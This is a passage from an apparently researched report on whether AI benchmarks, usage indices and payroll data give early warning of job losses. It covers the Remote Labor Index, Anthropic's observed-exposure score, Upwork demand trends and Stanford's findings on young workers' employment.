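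Researchers took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", or sudden jumps in AI's ability to do particular tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) drew the hopeful conclusion that companies and workers have time to prepare.

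The MIT study covers thousands of tasks, so it is much better evidence about the breadth of progress than GDPval, which has 220. But the two tests differ greatly on speed, with the MIT figures rising by around eight points a year and the best GDPval score by 26 points in about five months. The tests' different standards may partly explain this gap. Models already met the MIT study's minimal standard on most tasks in 2024, which left less room for gains. Many models may have been just short of GDPval's professional standard in 2025, in which case a modest improvement in quality would have turned many losses into wins.

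Employers could see the same kind of jump even if ability rises smoothly. In OpenAI's formula, trying the model first saves time only if $w$ is above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed an expert down, while the later o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have roughly broken even. A firm watching its costs would have gone from having no reason to use the model to having a slight one, without any dramatic change in the technology. Epoch AI's staff began to automate their chart-making in much this way, once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

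## The Remote Labor Index and the freelance market it draws on

A client who decides that AI can do a freelancer's work can stop posting jobs without laying anyone off. If AI is displacing people, the effect should therefore appear early on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork. The Remote Labor Index takes most of its projects from Upwork freelancers, so researchers can compare AI's performance on the test with changes in demand on the same platform.

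### How the index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, described the benchmark, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, paying $41 per project on average. After discarding more than half of the samples and adding about 30 projects from elsewhere online, they had 240. The originals took a professional 29 hours on average and were worth about $144,000 in total. A few very large projects pull the average up, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. (The professionals reported the times and prices themselves.)

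In one project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements of an apartment. The client wants three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, and a set of technical drawings. The AI gets the same files as the professional and is told not to ask questions.

Three people then compare the AI's files with the professional's, knowing which is which, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The index is a harder test than GDPval, mainly because the projects are longer and many require video, audio or 3D models.

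Mazeika and colleagues reported that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone could produce nearly the same figure because almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's other checks are more reassuring. The researchers re-examined every pass, and when they judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves, they found no case where a judge had wrongly failed the AI.

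Judging took only 11 minutes on average, because the failures were often obvious. One AI delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. About 36% of AI submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. As the work improves, judges will need longer to find the faults, and Mazeika and colleagues expect them to disagree more often.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

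In October 2025 the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Setup | Projects passed | Automation rate |
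|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Its own agent software | 6 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | New setup, $50 per project | 15 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | New setup, $50 per project | 20 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | New setup, $150 per project | 38 | 15.8% |

The first published score for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%, but covered only 218 projects. Even the full 240 is a small sample. If it is treated as random, the 95% range is roughly 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may well do better.

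Some of the gain came from running the agents in a better setup. In 2025, agents could spend up to $30 on a project but spent $2.34 on average. Sessions on Scale AI's computer-use system ended after an hour by default. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. It also added a separate AI agent, a critic, that opens the finished files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the budget runs out.

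The Center did not report a test of Fable 5 in the old setup or of Manus in the new one, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the setup. The best comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had the same tools and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 passed 18 more projects. It had three times the budget, but the Center set that mainly to cover Anthropic's higher prices for the model, so most of the difference probably comes from the model. Opus 4.8 passed ten more projects than Opus 4.6, but both the model and the setup changed between those two tests.

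The setup could also have helped Fable 5 more than the others, since a better model can make better use of a critic's comments. This matters when using the index as a warning, because if a good setup would have doubled the 2025 scores, clients could already have automated more work than the first results suggested. A score near zero can mean either that AI can't do the work or that the testers limited it to an hour and a few dollars.

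The larger budgets also reduce AI's cost advantage. A client who spent the full $150 on every project and got a usable result 15.8% of the time would pay about $950 per success, compared with an average of $633 per project for a professional. Real costs would be lower, because most projects finish below the cap and a sensible client would try AI only on work it tends to do well.

### An AI judge that was too generous

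Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until the judge passed about 3% of their work, as people had. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
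| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. On the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch this, and using such software is one of the things current agents do worst.

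The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So it would be good enough for tracking which developer is ahead, the main purpose of rankings such as GDPval-AA. But it would be a bad way to trigger a policy. If a government had promised to act when the automation rate reached 15%, the AI judge's scores would have triggered action for two models that people scored below 9%.

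### Longer projects weren't harder

The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates on freelance work stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. These results don't support the natural expectation that AI will take over small jobs first and work its way up. They also differ from the pattern behind METR's time horizons, which describe a model's ability by the length of task it can complete and depend on longer tasks being harder.

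The models still couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The best model had only 38 successes, too few to rule out a modest effect of task length. But the data suggest that the type of work matters more than its size, so the trouble Upwork reports with its small contracts may have more to do with the type of work than with the size of the contracts.

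### Writers lost work before the index existed

The first signs of displacement came within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) described research at Washington University's business school that used Upwork data and found that freelancers' work and income both fell. The researchers began with writers, proofreaders and copy editors. They chose freelancers because clients can quickly switch short-term work to AI. Xiang Hui, one of the researchers, said "there is little friction in this marketplace."

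According to The Decoder, other researchers studied client demand using 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, demand for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with manual-intensive work. Demand for writing fell most, by 30%, and demand for software and web development fell by 21%.

Entrepreneur reported simple counts of freelance postings from November 2022 to February 2024. Writing postings fell by 33% and translation postings by 19%, while video editing postings rose by 39% and web development postings also grew. The two sets of figures may disagree about web work because they cover different periods and use different methods. Demand for web work can fall relative to demand for manual work and still grow in absolute terms. Both sets show a decline in writing by February 2024, 20 months before the index's first score.

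### A longer look at Upwork contracts

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), of UCLA's business school, tracked demand for much longer in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. In March 2026 they collected searchable Upwork profiles and reconstructed the work histories of 49,610 freelancers who had been active in 2022 and had completed 2.26 million contracts since January 2021.

They then asked whether demand changed more for freelancers whose work was more exposed to AI. They took the direct exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and rescaled them so that translation, the most exposed category, had a value of 1. Their basic equation is

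$$\log(1 + c) = \beta_0 + \rho E + \lambda P + \theta (E \times P)$$

where $c$ is the number of contracts a freelancer gets in a quarter, $E$ is exposure, and $P$ is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 onwards and 0 before that. The term $\lambda P$ captures changes that affected every category equally, such as clients leaving Upwork. What remains is $\theta$, the extra change in the most exposed category compared with one that isn't exposed at all. It came out at −0.0725, or a fall of about 7.0%. For the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026, the fall was 9.6%.

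This comparison is better evidence about AI than a simple count of postings, but it assumes that exposed and unexposed work would have followed similar paths without ChatGPT. That assumption may be wrong, because rising interest rates seem to hit exposed occupations harder, and the equation doesn't account for this.

The sample also leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026. If they had lost the most work, the true fall was larger. It excludes people with no contracts in 2022 too, so a contract that went to a newcomer looks like lost demand. And because more than half of the quarterly counts are zero, the logarithm gives only a rough percentage.

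Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied who still gets hired. They used freelancers' profiles and prices to predict how many contracts each would win, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the combined importance of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% compared with unexposed work, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. By the final year, demand had also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

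They call this the commoditisation of labour. If AI helps a weak writer produce work almost as good as a strong writer's, clients have less reason to pay for the strong one. Their data can't show that rates fell, because they include each person's posted rate only as of March 2026. But the Remote Labor Index couldn't detect this kind of harm even in principle, because a person still does the job.

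### What Upwork and OpenAI report

Before the index came out, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* had already found that AI was replacing the lowest-value jobs, particularly in writing and translation, and called the effect "limited and transitional". Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (June 2025) reported new Upwork data showing that freelancers' earnings from AI jobs had risen by 25% in a year.

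On Upwork's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, managers said that AI was noticeably reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The same article cites Vollna, an outside data firm that counted over 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

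A fall that broad is hard to blame entirely on AI, since clients may also have moved to other platforms or cut their budgets. After removing platform-wide changes, Siddiq and Zhang find a much smaller decline in exposed work, which suggests that AI's effect is smaller than the raw decline. The extra ten points lost by entry-level jobs are stronger evidence of AI's effect, since those jobs are often simple tasks that a client can now do with a chatbot.

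Little of this showed in Upwork's finances. StockStory's *UPWK Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) reported that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.7% lower than a year earlier, although the company cut its full-year forecast from $775 million to $740 million. In its third-quarter remarks, Upwork (2026) described a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". Investors would prefer that description to one about beginners losing jobs, but both can be true. Many small contracts can disappear without much effect on total spending, so a government watching the total would miss the loss.

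A joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, published in November 2026 and summarised in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gave the details. Compared with other jobs in the same subcategory and month, AI-related jobs had fixed budgets about 52% higher and involved 41% more hours over the first 90 days, but their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect more work, with little sign of better hourly pay.

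OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork earns money from the contracts, so both gain if freelancers see AI as a source of work. The numbers may well be right, but these comparisons cover only jobs that clients posted, so they miss the work that displaced freelancers lost because clients never posted it. The figures are also correlations, and clients with bigger projects may simply be more likely to ask for AI.

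### Why the index missed the losses

Demand for freelance writing and translation fell while the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was close to zero. The index's exclusion of small writing and translation jobs explains only part of this mismatch.

It does leave out most writing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark meant to track future progress. For an early warning it is a serious flaw, because it removes the workers who were already losing jobs. Suppose writing had made up a fifth of the projects and AI had passed half of them. The first score would have been

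$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 2.5\% = 12\%$$

instead of 2.5%, and the headline would have been very different.

Translation, however, is one of the 23 categories in the index, and many of the projects are cheap. The median price is $200, and more than half of the priced projects fall in the range up to $500, where Upwork says AI is hurting demand. AI failed nearly all of them in 2025, so high prices don't explain why the losses don't show up in the index. Translation is also too small a part of the index to affect the average much. The largest groups of projects are in fields like video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture.

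The standard for passing probably matters too. The index measures whether AI can finish a whole project as well as a professional, working alone and without asking questions. A shop owner who needs a product description may accept something worse, or may fix a chatbot's draft in ten minutes. Either way, the freelancer loses the contract, even though the AI would have failed the test.

The exposure scores did better here. *GPTs are GPTs* rated translators as the most exposed occupation in March 2023, before most of the decline, and Siddiq and Zhang found that demand fell more where those ratings were higher. A freelance translator who took the score seriously would have had some useful warning, but no estimate of how much work would disappear.

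The index may still be a leading indicator for the work it covers. Postings for video editing were growing strongly in early 2024, when AI could do almost none of it to a professional standard. If the automation rate keeps rising and demand for video, 3D and design work then drops further than demand for other freelance work, the index will have been an early warning. To test this, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI would need to publish scores by category and include many more projects. Each category now averages about ten projects, so a single project can move the category's score by ten points.

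## The Anthropic Economic Index: what workers use AI for

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published statistics from its records of Claude use in the Anthropic Economic Index. In principle, a usage index like this could show AI taking over work that it still does worse than a professional. For example, when a shop owner settles for a chatbot's product description, the Remote Labor Index doesn't change, but the chatbot's developer has a record of the conversation.

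### From a conversation to an occupation

The Index covers conversations on Claude.ai, which Anthropic (2026) treats as consumer use, and requests that software sends to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which come mostly from businesses. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or private life, and how much Claude decided on its own. Claude also matches each transcript to an O*NET task, and so to an occupation. A request to debug a program counts towards programmers, even if the person who sent it isn't one.

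Anthropic then classifies each conversation as automation or augmentation. In automation, Claude does the task with little or no input from the user. This includes direct instructions ("translate this document") and feedback loops, such as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Augmentation covers more collaborative uses, such as learning how to do something. In the first report, 43% of use was automation and 57% was augmentation, according to eWeek's *Understanding AI's Impact on the Economy*.

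A conversation can count as automation without replacing anyone, such as when a translator asks Claude for a first draft and spends the afternoon correcting it.

Earlier reports each relied on seven days of data, but for the June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day. Around the US tax deadline in April, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone could have made accountants look newly exposed. Anthropic also began labelling what Claude produced, such as a report or a script, and reporting chat and API use separately by month. In mid-November, Anthropic's Index page still listed 26 June as its last update.

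In the new data, the measured level of automation depends heavily on the product. In chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt, although the requests are similar. The automation share could therefore rise because people switch products, even if their tasks stay the same.

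Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third gave a junior colleague more than a 60% chance of losing theirs. The second figure is less alarming than it would be from a random sample of workers, because about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

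### Observed exposure, step by step

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned the Index into a score for each occupation. They are economists at Anthropic, and they call the score, observed exposure, a measure of "AI displacement risk". It takes four steps:

1. Take each task's rating from *GPTs are GPTs*, which is 1, 0.5 or 0, and drop the tasks rated 0.
2. Keep a task only if Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it.
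3. Give the task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentation.
4. Average over the occupation, counting each task by the share of working time it takes.

In simplified form,

$$\text{observed exposure} = \sum_i t_i \, u_i \, w_i$$

where $t_i$ is the share of working time spent on task $i$, $u_i$ is 1 if the task passes the first two steps and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ runs from 0.5 to 1 as use becomes more automated.

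Here is the invented festival officer again, with invented hours and Claude use:

| Task | Share of time | Claude use at work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the programme notes | 20% | Common, as augmentation | 10% |
| Answer ticket holders' questions | 30% | Too rare to count | 0% |
| Meet performers | 25% | Dropped in step 1 | 0% |
| Summarise the visitor survey | 5% | Common, fully automated | 5% |
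| Put up signs | 20% | Dropped in step 1 | 0% |

Observed exposure is 15%. The theoretical score, averaged over time in the same way, is 37.5%. If users began handing over the programme notes entirely to AI, observed exposure would rise to 25%.

A task either passes the usage filter or fails it, so once a task has passed, its use could grow tenfold without raising the score, as long as the mix of automation and augmentation stayed the same. This is a serious drawback for an early warning, because jobs are probably at risk when use spreads from a few enthusiasts to most employers.

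Across computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, whose main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero observed exposure.

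Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow towards the theoretical score as AI improves and spreads. Their example is authorising drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed but which Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do. The law or a pharmacy's software might prevent this use of AI. Pharmacies might also be using another company's AI, in which case the gap between the two scores would reflect Claude's market share more than how much work remains for people.

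The first step causes a different problem because it relies on what raters in early 2023 believed models could do. If today's models can do a task that the raters marked 0, the score still leaves it out. Tasks marked 0 made up only 3% of Claude use in the four Index reports that Massenkoff and McCrory used, but that share should grow as models improve. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings.

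### Unemployment, hiring and pay

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% with no exposure, using the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's launch, and the small rise among exposed workers was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They estimate that the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore catch what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. It could miss the loss of one job in 200, or people who gave up looking for work.

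New graduates can also be missing, because they often have no previous occupation for the survey to record. So Massenkoff and McCrory counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's launch, the rate at which they started jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, while workers over 25 saw no such fall. The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Rising interest rates are another possible cause. But the result is consistent with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records and found falling employment among young workers, concentrated in occupations where AI automates work.

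If AI caused the slowdown, the observed exposure score came too late to warn of it. The two groups' hiring rates diverged in 2024. Anthropic published its first Index report in February 2025 and the score, which uses Claude records from 2025, in March 2026. The study sorts occupations by that 2025 usage and examines what had happened to them since 2022, so it tests the score against past outcomes.

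In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's data on 321 occupations and reported that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employers adjusted employment much more than pay, though their result concerns young workers. The wage effect in the Apollo study was largest among low-paid service workers, at 24.3%, which is surprising if AI is the cause. It may partly reflect the end of the unusually fast pay rises that low-paid workers got after the pandemic.

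### One forecast agreeing with another

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with employment projections for 2024 to 2034 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' 75% exposure would have projected growth about 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with no exposure. The theoretical score alone showed no such link, and they take the result as "some validation" of the new measure.

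Comparison with the BLS projections is weak validation, because actual employment in 2034 is not yet known. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes the figures as what would happen under specific assumptions, including that technology advances much as it has in the past. If AI breaks with the past, the projections could be wrong in the occupations where a warning matters most. Massenkoff and McCrory note that earlier official projections added little to what extending past trends would have predicted.

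The two forecasts also share some reasoning. BLS staff have used estimates of AI exposure to decide which occupations to research, and BLS (2025) explained how they had already built expected AI effects into the 2023 to 2033 projections. If BLS analysts and Anthropic's economists both believe that AI will reduce the need for customer service staff, their numbers will agree whether or not it does.

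In August 2026, BLS began sorting occupations into four levels of AI exposure, using three theoretical scores together with Anthropic's observed exposure and a similar score from Microsoft. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that a category is not a forecast of job growth or decline. But if BLS staff use the categories to choose which occupations to research, Anthropic's numbers will have influenced BLS's projections, and future agreement between the two will be an even weaker check on Anthropic's numbers.

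### Why measure before the damage is visible

Massenkoff and McCrory argue for setting up the measurement now, while any effects are still small. The pandemic raised unemployment so suddenly that nobody needed sophisticated statistics to see it. They think AI's effects could look more like those of the internet or of trade with China, where economists still dispute how many jobs were lost. A framework built in advance would help most when the effects are ambiguous, and might identify vulnerable jobs before the losses are visible.

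This is a good argument, and it holds even if observed exposure turns out to be a poor forecast. Economists who choose their exposure score after seeing the job figures can find one that fits. That would be harder for Anthropic, because it has already published its score and comparison groups. But the commitment is loose, because the paper sets no threshold for how large a gap would count as disruption, and Anthropic expects both the usage data and the theoretical ratings to change.

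### What Claude's records leave out

Computer and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of Claude use, so programmers rank first partly because Anthropic's customers are an unusual group. The usage filter reduces this bias, because further use of a task doesn't count once the task has passed. But an occupation can still look unaffected if its workers prefer another company's AI.

Business use is harder to measure. The Index includes API requests only if they go directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service. Even for requests in the sample, BLS notes that the data don't show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. In the June survey, for example, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many of those managers were presumably using Claude for other occupations' tasks,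 such as writing code or marketing copy. That could mean that a manager no longer needs to hire someone for those tasks, or just that she is doing extra work that nobody would have been hired to do.

The sorting also contains errors. The best available check is of a similar Microsoft system, which *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested on 195 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people labelling the same conversation's work activities scored about 0.51, and the AI and a person scored about 0.40. The AI was therefore only somewhat less consistent than people, who often disagreed with each other. Random errors should partly cancel out over millions of conversations, but a systematic error, such as always filing requests to polish an email under the same occupation, would not.

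### Usage may rise at the same time as job losses

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its usage measures provide "a leading indicator of AI's potential economic impacts". Whether they do depends on how employers use AI. If staff experiment for a year before their company reorganises, usage will rise well before jobs disappear. But if a company buys a system to answer customers and stops replacing call-centre staff who leave that same month, usage and displacement will start together, and a quarterly report would appear only after displacement had begun.

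Anthropic's later research offers some evidence for both. Its *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. That suggests a gradual process, in which people already in a job might get some notice from usage, but those looking for their first job would get little. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's own staff as a possible preview of the wider economy. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. At this one very unusual employer, the share of junior technical positions among the jobs it was hiring for fell at the same time as agent hours rose.

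Usage can also fall when AI displaces workers. If a company lays off ten copywriters who used Claude every day and has one automated system do their work, the number of conversations could drop while AI does more of the work.

### Do other companies' indices rank occupations alike?

Microsoft's score comes from 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues matched them to 332 work activities that many occupations share, such as responding to customer inquiries. An occupation's score is

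$$a = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \geq 0.05\%] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_j$$

The first term is 1 if activity $j$ makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_j$ is the activity's importance to the occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did, then average the two.

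Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives all score near the top, which fits other evidence. But baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30 as a group, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29 and well above lawyers and judges at 0.17. Presumably this is because hotel work involves a lot of explaining and answering questions, which chatbots do best. A government that treated the score as a warning would retrain hotel porters before lawyers. Tomlinson and colleagues say it would be a mistake to infer job or wage losses from their score.

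The available comparisons show moderate agreement between the indices:

| Comparison | Occupations | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure and *GPTs are GPTs* | 756 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Claude use and Microsoft's score | 586 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The first row comes from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) and overstates the agreement, because observed exposure is partly calculated from the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings. The second row, from a personal analysis called *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), compares two independent sources, but it uses raw Claude usage. A few occupations dominate that usage, which lowers the ordinary correlation, so the rank correlation of 0.49 is the fairer figure. Both sources would usually rank a writer as more exposed than a roofer, but they would often rank two office jobs in opposite orders.

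The two indices also relate differently to pay. Microsoft's score has almost no correlation with wages (0.13), while the most exposed workers in Anthropic's data earn 47% more than the unexposed. Policies based on the two indices would help quite different people.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's public figures on ChatGPT use from 2025 cover only 41 broad work activities, too few to rank occupations finely. OpenAI's newer research includes job titles, which the Index lacks. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise and found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. These may be the workers AI helps most, or the ones whose work it is becoming able to do without them. The data can't show which is true, and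 they don't include the juniors whom these organisations decided not to hire.

### Developers reporting on their own products

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all sell the technology whose effects they are measuring, and only they can see the conversations. Heavy use impresses customers and investors, while evidence of job losses makes regulation more likely. A developer would therefore benefit most from finding widespread use and no job losses, and the results published so far have been fairly close to that.

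Google's report is the clearest case for caution. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed nearly 15 million interactions and found that attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of use in non-routine cognitive work. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which covers all tasks and includes conversations where the user keeps asking for changes. Iscenko and colleagues concluded that the data contain no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a large scale. But the classified data leave out paid API use and Google's enterprise products, where a company replacing staff with software would most likely appear. They disclose this gap and urge prudence, but the gap is too large for the data to support their conclusion.

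Anthropic's record is harder to read as self-serving. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount. The company also published the slowdown in young people's hiring and the fall in its own junior recruitment. When the hiring chart in the March paper turned out to have its labels reversed, Anthropic corrected it within three days, according to TechInformed. (Predictions of enormous effects can also be good advertising for a company that sells AI.)

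AI companies seem less likely to falsify their data outright than to make choices that outsiders can't check, such as which products to include or what to count as automation. Chatterji and colleagues, all of them OpenAI employees or paid contractors, used only a random sample of the public companies among OpenAI's customers, to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information. This precaution is reasonable for a business, but data restricted in this way are a poor basis for a public warning system. Letting outside economists run their own classifiers on the records, under the same privacy rules, would help more than disclosing anything further about methods.

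Publication is also voluntary. BLS now relies on Anthropic and Microsoft for both of its measures of actual AI use, and notes that the information was free to the public "at the time of compilation".

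## Employment records in exposed occupations since 2022

Researchers can use payroll records to test whether jobs disappeared in occupations with high exposure scores. The most closely watched records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they updated in August 2026 with data up to June.

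The researchers followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They used the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### A 19% gap among the youngest workers

Across all ages, they found no mass displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to their less exposed peers, the shortfall was

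$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

Only about half of that is an actual fall in jobs. The rest is growth that exposed occupations missed out on.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because they fired more. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Junior developers who already had jobs, for example, were about as secure as before, but applicants were less likely to be hired.

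Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports the same pattern as annual rates. Since ChatGPT's launch, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, as updated on 21 October 2026, has the latest figures. Over the past year, employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed group and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. Employment of young women fell in both groups, by 5.4% in the most exposed and 3.6% in the least exposed. The decline in the least exposed group suggests that something besides AI is also reducing young women's employment.

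The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the Anthropic Economic Index's split between automation and augmentation with employment growth. Young people's employment grew about 10 points less in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automation (a typical-sized difference between occupations). This link weakened steadily with age, and there was no such link between augmentation and young people's employment growth.

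### Why the headline figure changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November version from Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16%. The sequence of 13%, 16% and 19% overstates how fast the gap grew, because the method changed. Under the new method, the gap grew by four points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

The older figures came from comparing more and less exposed workers inside the same firm in the same month. This comparison cancels out declines shared across a whole firm, which matters because young people in exposed occupations may simply have worked for firms that were in trouble.

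For the 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, which affect about 30% of the sample. The simple comparison barely changed, but the within-firm estimates were more sensitive. They still point towards a decline, though their precision varies between samples. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledged that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. This weakens the study, because the within-firm comparison was its main protection against attributing to AI a decline that had other causes.

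### Studies that find little or nothing

*Tracking the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a running series of updates from the Budget Lab at Yale, found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the monthly US household survey, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A follow-up that controlled for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations also found no relationship.

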